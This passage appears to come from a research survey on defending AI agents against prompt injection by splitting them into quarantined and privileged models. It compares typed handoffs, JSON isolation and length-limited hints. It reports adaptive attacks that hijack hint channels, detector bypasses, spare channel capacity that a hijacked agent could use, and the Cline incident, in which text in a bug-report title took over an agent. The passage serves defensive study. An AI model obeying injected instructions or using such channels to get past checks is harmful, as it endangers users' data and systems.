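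With its policies on, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack that broke them. Using GPT-4o, it completed 59% of the office tasks and 48% of the Slack tasks. A simpler agent completed 37% and 20% under the same kind of policies, and 75% and 93% with no policies. These results don't test the yes/no and list handoffs, because Costa and colleagues found constrained decoding unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks and left it out of the version they evaluated. The evidence for typed handoffs comes mainly from the three agents that Jacob and colleagues built.

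### Structured text is not a narrow handoff

Many systems pass messages between models in JSON, a text format of named fields and values. A JSON message can look as restricted as the handoffs above and still carry an attack. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured how much protection the format provides by itself. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents with many tools. They used attacks from a public challenge organised by Microsoft, in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages.

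Cheng and Tsao split the assistant in two. One agent reads the emails and can only store a summary, while the other can send email but sees only the summary. They tested this isolation and JSON formatting separately and together:

| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, JSON formatting | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two isolated agents, no JSON | 2 | 0.31% |
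| Two isolated agents with JSON | 0 | 0% |

The top row shows 100% because the researchers kept only the attacks that had worked against the undefended agent. They ran 22,899 different attacks against that agent, which used GPT-5 mini, and 649 of them (2.83%) worked. Models don't respond identically every time, so some of the 649 would probably have failed in a second run. Part of the improvement in the other rows may therefore have nothing to do with the defences. The researchers also didn't run the other 22,250 attacks against the defended designs, or write new attacks aimed at those designs.

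Even so, the drop from 92 successes to 2 is strong evidence that isolation caused most of the reduction. The further drop from 2 to 0 could easily be due to chance.

The JSON messages had fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items. The summary was free text, and 63.7% of the summaries in the full design still contained injected content. A check for suspicious phrases recorded matches but blocked nothing. The second agent ignored the injected content in these tests, but the format did not force it to. Similarly, free-text hints with a length limit reduce attacks in experiments but, as *Twin Agent* (2026) acknowledges, offer no formal guarantee.

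### Valid values can be false

A schema can't ensure that a score is fair, only that it falls within a set range, such as 0 to 10. Anyone who hijacks the quarantined model can choose any value the schema allows. A dishonest reviewer may not need to hijack it, because a convincing lie about a broken zip will lower a rucksack's support score just as an injected command would. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading content from their definition of prompt injection and list it as a limitation of their method.

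Using the median gives the shopping agent some protection against planted reviews. If five honest reviews have support scores of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9, the median is 8. One planted score of 0 lowers it to 7.5, whereas the average would fall from 7.8 to 6.5. To bring the median down to 0, an attacker needs six planted reviews, one more than the number of honest ones. But a product with a single review gets whatever score that review's author can induce.

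The bug fixer has no such averaging to protect it. A false report could point it to a correct password check and label it "incorrect conditional logic", and the agent might then weaken the check while trying to fix it. The attack test would have missed this because it counted an attack as successful only if the agent created a particular file. Typed handoffs therefore still need limits on the agent's actions, like those on the household's bank tool.

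Models also produce valid but false values when nobody is attacking them. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) describes a small model that was asked to schedule a 30-minute meeting with Leo. It returned a valid calendar entry that calendar software would have accepted. The date, time, guest and topic were right, but the length was 180 minutes.

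### Does a schema make the model reason worse?

In Ray's test, the model made far more mistakes when the software enforced the schema than when the prompt only asked for JSON. If that happened generally, a narrow handoff would make the quarantined model's answers less accurate as well as leaving information out. Researchers have argued about this since *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that format restrictions reduced performance on reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of a set of school maths problems in ordinary text and 75% in JSON with no specified fields, but only 49% when the prompt specified the fields.

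The results were better for classification. On a task of choosing among 49 possible diseases, JSON mode considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy, perhaps because it ruled out unusable answers. Some of the losses on other tasks came from the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so it had to answer before doing any working.

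Kurt rejected the finding in *Say What You Mean*, a November 2024 post on the blog of .txt, which sells software for structured output. Kurt argued that the tests had not compared formatted and unformatted answers fairly. The models in that dispute are now old, but later studies have examined whether the loss comes from the request for a format or from the software that enforces it.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. Across six models with downloadable weights, average accuracy was 61.5% with free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it, so most of the loss came with the request. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. But when software forced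 GPT-5.4 nano to use XML, another format with named fields, its maths accuracy fell by 59 percentage points because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. This did not happen with JSON.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect enforcement to be harmless under the right conditions. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, consider a model that has finished its reasoning and is about to write its answer. Let P be the probability that it writes the correct answer without enforcement, and let Zₜ be the share of probability, at step t of writing that answer, that belongs to tokens the schema allows. Blocking the other tokens and rescaling the rest changes the probability of the correct answer to

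P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so the probability of an allowed answer can rise but not fall. For example, if a model would answer "yes" with probability 60%, "no" with 20% and "perhaps" with 20%, a yes/no schema removes "perhaps" and raises "yes" to 75%, which helps if "yes" is correct.

The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer and that the reasoning before it stays the same. In tests on open models with matching prompts and formats, enforcement generally maintained or improved accuracy. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from ruling out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly eight letters when the question involved eight names.

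*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite cause. Asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. A designer therefore can't assume that enforcing JSON will preserve a particular model's accuracy. These results are still consistent with the proof if enforcement altered or cut short the reasoning.

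The task's difficulty for the model also seems to matter. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models 100 difficult maths problems with three kinds of prompt: a simple request to think step by step, a detailed request for an analysis in prose, and a request for the same analysis in JSON.

| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
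| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5. Fan's results probably differ because Fan used harder problems, a longer schema and a limit on output length. Fan found that Haiku lost accuracy largely because its answers hit that limit, but GPT-4o mini still lost 28 points when the limit was four times as high. Stronger models may also lose some accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths, although that is a difference of only seven answers out of 133.

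Very small models fare worst. Ray tested models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. On the calendar task, every output was valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%, nearly always because the meeting length was wrong. The loss of accuracy matters for designs that run a small quarantined model on the user's own machine.

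Most of these tests involve multi-step reasoning, whereas a quarantined model often only has to find a date or judge a review. *The Structured Output Benchmark* tests work closer to that. In that benchmark, enforcing a schema on three larger models extracting information from audio sources changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The shopping and scheduling agents didn't lose utility either.

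For harder judgements, the best-supported remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary text before filling in the schema. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini. Lee and colleagues used one call to answer and another to format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to answer only by filling in the inputs to a tool, it wrote no reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

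The quarantined model can reason at any length before answering without widening the handoff, provided the controller discards the reasoning and forwards only the final values. Several schemas in these studies put the reasoning in a field next to the answer. This is convenient for testing but unsafe for a handoff, because a controller that forwards the whole JSON object gives the privileged model free text written by a model that has just read the attacker's message.

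## Text hints with a length limit

The typed bug fixer's handoff had no field for what a function should do, though a short sentence could have described it. *Twin Agent*, a July 2026 paper by Hu, Jacob and colleagues, lets the quarantined model write such sentences but limits their length.

The paper calls the quarantined model the Explore Agent and the privileged model the Safe Agent. The Safe Agent sees only trusted text and the Explore Agent's hints. Hints could be up to 200 characters long in the AgentDojo tests and 100 in the others. Ordinary software cuts off or blocks anything longer.

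When the system fixes a bug, the untrusted text is the bug report. At each step, both agents see the same history of commands and results. The Explore Agent decides which command it would run next and whether the Safe Agent has enough information to choose the same one. If not, the Explore Agent sends it the missing fact, such as "should return an empty value for an empty string". Otherwise it sends nothing. The Safe Agent then chooses a command and runs it.

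### Sending only what the other agent lacks

A hint can be shorter than a summary because it only has to help with the next step, while a summary has to cover everything in the bug report that might matter later. Suppose the Safe Agent has traced a fault to one of eight equally likely files, and the report names the right one. The hint needs to convey only 3 bits, however long the report is.

The same point holds in general. Let S be what both agents know, U the untrusted text, and A the next action of an agent that can read both. Let M be any summary of U that, together with S, is enough to determine A. Then

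H(A | S) ≤ H(M | S) ≤ H(U | S)

H(A | S) is the average number of bits needed to convey A to someone who already knows S. An ideal hint therefore never needs more bits than a sufficient summary, and it needs fewer whenever the summary covers anything beyond the next action.

Shannon described a similar saving in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). A volunteer guessed a passage letter by letter, learning the right letter after each mistake, and got 89 of the 129 letters right. An identical twin who made the same guesses could reconstruct the passage from the 40 missed letters and their positions. Video compression similarly stores only the difference between a predicted frame and the real one.

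Hu and colleagues write their design goal as

minimise over h: D( π_s(T, h, I), π(T, U, I) ), subject to length(h) ≤ b

T is the trusted information, I is the history of the run and h is the hint. The function π gives the next action of an undefended agent that reads everything, π_s gives the Safe Agent's next action, and D measures how much the two actions differ. The Explore Agent should choose the hint of at most b characters that brings the Safe Agent's next action closest to the undefended agent's.

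The researchers instruct the Explore Agent to send only facts missing from the report, and no software solves the minimisation. On four example bugs, a language model judge rated the Safe Agent's path as much closer to the undefended agent's with hints than without them.

The formula also has no security constraint except the limit b. If an injection would hijack the undefended agent, the Safe Agent would match that agent most closely by obeying the injection too. Protection has to come from the length limit, the Safe Agent's own resistance and any checks on the hint.

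### How much fits into 100 characters

A standard English keyboard can type 95 different characters, counting the space. If every sequence is allowed, 100 characters can carry 100 × log₂ 95, or about 657 bits.

Ordinary English carries much less because readers can predict most of it. Shannon estimated about 1 bit per letter in long passages, or roughly 100 bits for 100 characters. His bounds for a letter that follows about 100 others were 0.6 and 1.3 bits. Letters are harder to guess when less text comes before them, as in a short hint. Adding up Shannon's bounds for the first 15 letters, and assuming that the bounds for the other 85 fall between his figures for the 15th and the 100th, gives a total of between about 75 and 215 bits for a 100-character hint.

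Shannon used only 26 letters and a space. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated the exercise with language models and a set of 93 characters, and its results with 100 characters of context fell within Shannon's bounds. On web text, the models' predictions kept improving up to about 10,000 characters of context. A hint that continues a long shared history may therefore carry less information than the estimate above, although file names and error codes are harder to predict than prose.

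An honest hint thus uses between a ninth and a third of the channel's capacity. A hijacked Explore Agent could use the rest, because the software that enforces the limit only checks the number of characters. Requiring hints to be ordinary English would remove most of this spare capacity, but it would still allow a sentence asking the Safe Agent to delete a file.

Bit counts are also a poor way to compare this design with typed handoffs. The typed bug fixer's handoff could carry about 180 bits, which is within the range for a 100-character English hint. The typed handoff is safer because none of its possible messages contains a sentence written by the attacker.

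### Results with fixed attacks

Hu and colleagues tested bug fixing on 232 real bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. They added an instruction to each bug report telling the agent either to delete a file or to write a secret code into one. They also used AgentDojo and 60 customer-management and finance tasks from the DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark.

| Test | Model | Design | Utility | Attack success rate |
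|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | Two agents, no communication | 0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
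| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

Without communication, the acting agent never learned what the bug was, so it fixed nothing. Short hints restored all the lost utility. With hints, the agent fixed three more bugs out of 232 and completed one more AgentDojo task out of 97 than the undefended agent, but these gains are too small to be meaningful. In the DecodingTrust-Agent tests, two of the 60 attacks still succeeded with each model, even though the attacks were not designed to defeat Twin Agent.

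AgentDojo's overall score doesn't show that utility on the Slack tasks, one of its four settings, fell from 90.5% to 66.7% (from 19 of 21 tasks to 14). Utility rose from 40.0% to 55.0% in travel and from 43.8% to 56.2% in banking, and changed little in the office workspace.

The paper doesn't explain the drop, but the length limit may be responsible. Debenedetti and colleagues describe the Slack tasks as reading web pages and files and sending messages. All tool outputs count as untrusted in this test, so any text the Safe Agent needs to pass on must reach it in hints of at most 200 characters. CaMeL can instead move a long text in a variable that its planner never reads.

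The comparison with CaMeL slightly favours Twin Agent. To save computing costs, the researchers gave CaMeL's planner only three attempts at a working program instead of the usual ten. They estimate that ten attempts would raise its utility from the measured 30.9% to about 35%. *AutoDojo* (2026) found a similar 28.1% with the same model on three of the four settings, but 52.6% with GPT-5.4 mini. CaMeL's disadvantage may therefore be much smaller with other models.

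### An attack aimed at the design

The researchers also tested attacks on the bug fixer by an adversary who knew how Twin Agent worked, including the exact instructions given to its injection detector. These attacks gained complete control of what the Explore Agent sent. They made the Safe Agent carry out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 tasks, or 4.7%.

Two safeguards helped keep that number down. The Safe Agent's instructions describe hints as untrusted background information that it must not treat as commands. The detector, a language model with a short prompt, reads each hint and blocks it if it looks suspicious. Malicious hints got past the detector in 57 tasks, about a quarter of the total. In 46 of those, the Safe Agent still didn't do what the attacker wanted, usually because it checked the hint against the code and found the real bug. In a separate comparison on a subset of bugs,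 each safeguard improved security and the combination worked best.

The detector therefore mattered a great deal. Once a malicious hint had reached the Safe Agent, the attack succeeded in 11 of 57 tasks (19%). If the blocked hints had been equally persuasive, the overall success rate without the detector would also have been about 19%, instead of 4.7%. This estimate is rough because the blocked hints may have been more or less persuasive than those that got through.

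Hu and colleagues ran the 11 failed tasks five more times each, and none of the 55 runs failed. They conclude that the failures were random, which fits the evidence. But random failures still help an attacker who can keep trying. If each malicious report had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker who filed 15 of them would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers count any successful attack as a security failure, and suggest a better detector or a vote among several runs.

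Attackers can adapt to a better detector too. *AutoDojo* tested PIGuard, a detector that scans tool outputs, by having a language model rewrite the injections until some got through. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. PIGuard also reduced utility from 66.7% to 43.9%. Twin Agent's detection task is easier because the detector checks one short hint at a time, which leaves an attacker little space to disguise an instruction.

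### Changing the length

Because the limit is a single number, a designer can adjust it without redesigning the handoff. The researchers tried limits from 50 to 200 characters, as well as no limit. Longer hints increased both utility and the attack success rate. The paper concludes that capacity governs the trade-off between security and utility.

The evidence for the shape of that trade-off is limited. The utility figures come from 20 bugs, so each bug changes the result by 5 percentage points. If the true success rate were 60%, chance alone could move the measured rate by about 20 points in either direction.

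The attack figures are also weak, because they come from a test that checked only the Safe Agent's next command. At 100 characters, no attacks succeeded in that test, but the full-length tasks produced the 11 failures. The experiment supports the general direction of the trade-off, but a designer can't use it to estimate how much risk another 50 characters would add.

With limits of 50 and 100 characters, fixing a bug cost about twice as much as with the undefended agent, because two agents work through each task.

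### Do short injections fail?

The design assumes that strong models are hard to hijack with short text. Hu and colleagues base this on their observation that successful attacks on the latest models tend to be long. Their adaptive test supports the assumption for GPT-5.2 with 100-character hints and both safeguards, but other research shows that it fails for some models.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, tested a system that writes many kinds of injection. Its systematic search found successful attacks on Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights. Their median length was 31 words, or about 170 characters at Shannon's average of 4.5 letters per word plus spaces, so many would have fitted into the 200-character hints that Twin Agent used on AgentDojo. Successful attacks from three rival systems were longer, with medians of 70 to 219 words, so the length of known attacks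 partly depends on how people search for them.

Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to hijack. None of the four attack systems hijacked it in more than 6 of 97 scenarios, though some tried hundreds of times per scenario. These attacks reached the agents through ordinary tool outputs, without Twin Agent's warning or detector, so they test the assumption about short text but not the whole design.

A real incident also counts against relying on length alone. Willison (2026) described a weakness in how Cline, which makes a coding assistant, used Claude to sort bug reports. The agent could run commands, and text in a report's title was enough to take it over. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown attacker reportedly exploited this weakness and another one to obtain publishing credentials. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to release an unauthorised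 version of Cline's software, which installed OpenClaw on users' computers. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had been exposed.

Using a more capable model doesn't reliably solve the problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models. They hijacked every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher scores on difficult science questions were slightly more resistant, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. The model's family and training seemed to matter more.

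*INFUSE* (2026) similarly found that attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Developers therefore need to retest a length limit whenever they change the Safe Agent's model.

### Why there is no formal guarantee

A designer can examine both possible answers in a yes/no handoff but not all 2⁶⁵⁷ possible hints. Hu and colleagues have no proof that connects a hint's length to the Safe Agent's behaviour. A command to delete a file can be as short as ten characters, so the limit can't stop an attacker from specifying a harmful action. The limit mainly leaves the attacker less room to persuade the model to take that action, and how much persuasion is needed varies between models.

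The limit also applies only to the hint itself. If the Safe Agent can open web pages or install software, a short hint could lead it to much longer text that the attacker controls.

The limit also doesn't cap the total per task, so twenty hints of 100 characters can carry about 13,000 bits. The Explore Agent has instructions not to repeat itself or send unnecessary hints, but a hijacked agent could ignore them. Hu and colleagues left out multi-turn attacks because they would have cost too much to run, so their 4.7% figure doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by combining hints.

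## Text-only handoffs between separate model calls

Twin Agent limits message length on the assumption that a short message gives an attacker little room to mislead its reader. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious use of the same idea. He imagined many copies of a careful person, or of a model trained to imitate one, working on a task together and sharing only written messages. If each copy reads only small pieces of the problem, the group might be harder to mislead than any single copy, a goal Christiano called "security amplification".

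### Why shorter messages might be safer

Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes a member of the group stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding members doesn't help by itself, because ten copies of the same person will all fall for the same argument.

His proposed defence is to split each question into simpler ones until nobody can split them further. If even the simplest attack is more complex than these basic questions, the group can break up any question complex enough to contain an attack before a member reads all of it. An attacker would then have to find a question that leads the group itself to write an attack and send it to one of its members, which should be harder. A group made up of such groups should be harder still to attack.

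To define complexity, Christiano imagines a person picking questions at random by whatever methods come to mind. If the person picks question Q with probability μ(Q), its complexity is −log μ(Q). Half the time, the person thinks of a larger question and picks one of the N sub-questions that would help to answer it. A sub-question Q′ therefore has a probability of at least

(μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

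where Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the larger questions that lead to it. If each of them contributes less than 1/2N of the total, Q′ is more probable than any of them, and therefore simpler. For example, "when did [a] happen?", where [a] stands for an event that the reader doesn't see, could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. With 16 sub-questions per question, each one has to leave out about 5 bits of the original, because log₂(2 × 16) = 5. Christiano expected that someone would find a better definition.

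Christiano also considered how to check that the basic questions are safe. One person writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. He guessed that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a team could test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ questions contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and "pretty unsafe" at 10³⁰. He based both figures on intuition, not on the results of such a search.

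Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calls a person who may read only messages from a limited set a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer can instead read as much as time allows, perhaps for 15 minutes or a day. Saunders converted Christiano's two figures into message lengths:

| Type of message | 10⁸ possible messages (27 bits) | 10³⁰ possible messages (100 bits) |
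|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |

The last row looks too generous. At Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per letter, 27 to 100 bits is only about 5 to 18 words of English. A single 100-character hint in Twin Agent carries 75 to 215 bits, which is close to or beyond the size that worried Christiano.

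Saunders points out that if the set of possible messages is limited, a written list of the overseer's responses to every message could replace the overseer. People could inspect the list in advance, just as a designer can examine both outcomes of a yes/no handoff. Such a system can perform a task only if the task could be done by passing messages between many copies of the list.

### Thinking that may not divide

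Some skills are hard to split up this way. The researcher Wei Dai gave the example of translation. A person who has learned French from many examples can translate a sentence but can't explain all the knowledge they used, so nobody can divide that knowledge among readers who each see a few words.

Christiano proposed splitting the task even though the translation would get worse and the group might end up looking up words in a dictionary. He called the resulting reader an "impoverished overseer". It was an open question whether enough such readers could still solve hard problems together, perhaps by learning when to trust outside experts such as human translators.

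Saunders thought this weakened one of the main attractions of the approach. A high-bandwidth overseer applies common sense to a task without spelling it out. With a low-bandwidth overseer, designers have to work out explicit steps for everything, including difficult philosophical questions. The AI then learns those steps instead of learning to reason as people do.

Christiano replied with a game about images, which Saunders quotes. Two debaters argue about what a picture shows, and the judge can't see it. One might say it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then support the claim about the ears by describing the lines at the edge of one. If they still disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily. But the debaters had seen the whole picture, so the game is better evidence for using short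 messages to check a judgement than for using them to produce one.

Very short messages work for some kinds of coordination. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained teams of agents that succeeded 38.8% of the time with 4-bit messages, compared with 35.2% with full communication and 13.8% with none.

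Splitting a task can also produce bad behaviour from harmless messages. One member might ask what the user wants, and another might ask which action would best achieve it. If the first answer is slightly wrong, the group may pursue the wrong goal very effectively, even though every member behaved well. Christiano thought avoiding this would require a better theory of which kinds of goal-seeking are dangerous. He later concluded that his procedure for splitting questions could not work on its own.

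### Answering sub-questions separately

Researchers at Anthropic tested a simpler division of work in 2023. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, wanted a model's written reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model really reached its answer. They compared three methods:

- In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons and answers in one context (the text a model can see during a call).
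- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes sub-questions and answers them, still in one context.
- In factored decomposition, a separate call answers each sub-question without seeing the original question, and a final call combines the answers.

For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model generates questions about when each band formed. The calls that answer these questions receive no information about whether the user expects a yes or a no.

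The researchers tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. To measure faithfulness, they added mistakes to the model's written reasoning or cut it short. If the answer stayed the same, it probably did not depend on that reasoning. They also tested prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model's reasoning never mentioned the suggestion, even when the suggestion influenced the model.

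| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Score for sensitivity to shortened reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Loss of accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition was 4.2 percentage points less accurate than chain of thought. A model that saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning got 79.7% right, so factored decomposition kept about a third of the accuracy gained from reasoning.

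Separate contexts explain only part of the gain in faithfulness. Most of the increased sensitivity to mistakes appeared once the model wrote sub-questions, even in one context. But resistance to the user's suggestion improved only when separate calls answered the sub-questions. Some of the suggestion's influence probably remained because the calls that wrote the sub-questions and combined the answers still saw it in the original question.

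The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without their context. When it got no useful answer, it might repeat the question instead of rewording it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also caution that they tested one model and could not directly observe its real reasoning.

### Passing on only the rule

In a July 2026 study with much newer models, separate contexts improved accuracy. Huan Zhu (2026), in *Think Through a Bottleneck*, introduced Hourglass Reasoning for tasks in which a model has to work out a rule from a few examples. A model that works in one long context may write a program that handles the examples as special cases and then fails on anything new. Hourglass divides the work among four kinds of call, none of which sees another's full conversation:

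1. One call describes what the examples have in common and writes some working notes.
2. Another uses the description and notes to write a rule, after which the software discards the notes.
3. A third turns the description and rule into a program, or into written instructions if the task doesn't allow code.
4. If the result fails on the examples, a fresh call revises the description and rule and writes the program again. This can happen up to five times.

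Every call also sees the original examples, so the restriction applies only to earlier reasoning, such as rejected drafts and old error messages. Any instructions an attacker planted in the examples would reach every call.

Huan Zhu compared Hourglass with self-refinement, in which a model repeatedly edits its current answer in response to errors. The tasks were 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, 45 chip designs to write in the Verilog hardware language, and 144 puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad. The table gives the scores on the first attempt:

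| Task | Model | Original task prompt | Self-refinement | Hourglass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | GPT-5.5 | not reported | 51.9% | 60.6% |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | not reported | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Chip design | GPT-5.5 | 31.1% | 44.4% | 57.8% |
| Chip design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 51.1% | 53.3% |
| Linguistics | GPT-5.5 | 58.3% | 25.0% | 46.5% |
| Linguistics | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6% | 32.6% | 63.1% |

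When the models had up to five attempts at each visual puzzle, Hourglass's lead over self-refinement grew to 14.0 points for GPT-5.5 and was 9.8 points for Gemini. On chip design, self-refinement received the same reorganised specification as Hourglass and achieved half of Hourglass's improvement over the original prompt with GPT-5.5.

The linguistics results resemble the problem Wei Dai raised about translation. On the first attempt, both models did better when they could answer directly than when they had to state a rule for another call to apply. With five attempts, Gemini did better with Hourglass (79.9% against 68.1%), but GPT-5.5 still did worse (63.1% against 67.4%). The scoring may explain part of the gap, because a rule counted as a failure unless the call applying it also reproduced several hidden examples exactly. Direct answers didn't have to pass this check.

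Further tests on the visual puzzles suggest that the separation between calls matters more than the format of the message. Requiring the same description and rule within one context lowered self-refinement's scores to 41.5% for GPT-5.5 and 31.6% for Gemini. Hourglass without a required format scored 58.6% and 73.6%, respectively.

In another variant, the revising call received the program but not the description or the rule, and the scores were 58.1% and 72.8%. The later work therefore did not depend on the written rule. A human reviewer who reads only the rule could miss something passed on in the program, so reviewers would have to check the program too.

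Revising in separate calls did not make up for a poor first draft. When an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the first description, rule and program and the stronger model revised them, the scores fell to 40.1% and 54.3%.

Hourglass used about three times as many tokens as self-refinement with GPT-5.5 and twice as many with Gemini. Part of its advantage may come from this extra computation, because Huan Zhu did not give self-refinement the same budget. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The messages have no length limit or fixed set of allowed values, so Hourglass offers no formal guarantee about what passes between calls.

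Hourglass probably avoided the loss of accuracy seen in the 2023 experiment partly because its calls keep the examples, whereas the 2023 calls that answered sub-questions no longer had the original question. The gain in accuracy is little evidence that Hourglass makes reasoning more faithful or resists attacks, since the study measured neither.

### The price of staying with text

Writing a message is slow because a model produces it one token at a time. It also loses information, because a model computes with long lists of numbers and words can express only part of what those numbers hold. Some researchers therefore let models share the numbers directly.

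Models that exchange more than text usually share the key-value cache. As a model processes text, it stores numbers in this cache for every token at each layer, then uses them to choose the next token. A model that receives another's cache can use what the other model computed without a text message describing it.

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a network to convert one model's cache and merge it into another's. Both models read the same question, and the receiving model writes the answer. In the text version, the first model instead writes an analysis for the second to read.

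With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and three different partners, sharing caches was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate than sharing text, on average over four sets of questions. For one partner, answering a question took 445 milliseconds with shared caches and 1,596 with text, of which 1,312 went to writing an 80-token message. The average speed-up ranged from 1.5 to 14 times, depending on the partner. The largest speed-up came with a partner that often failed to follow instructions and made the text exchange very slow.

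The method needs a separately trained converter for each pair of models. The gains were also smaller for larger receiving models, which already had more of the information the sending models could provide.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a method that needs no extra training. In one version, copies of the same model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes text. Each of the others reasons by feeding its final internal state back in as its next input for up to 80 steps, then passes its entire cache to the next agent.

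| Compared with agents that share text | Agents in a chain | Specialists reporting to a summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.8% higher | 4.6% higher |
| Output tokens | 70.8% fewer | 83.7% fewer |
| Speed | 4 times as fast | 4.3 times as fast |

The paper's headline 14.6% gain in accuracy is relative to a single model working alone. The 24 results for the Qwen3 models differ by only about 1.5 percentage points on average from those of text-sharing agents in a chain, and a few favour text. In these tests, the main drawback of text was that it took more time and tokens. Both research teams used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the drawbacks of text could be different for the largest current models.

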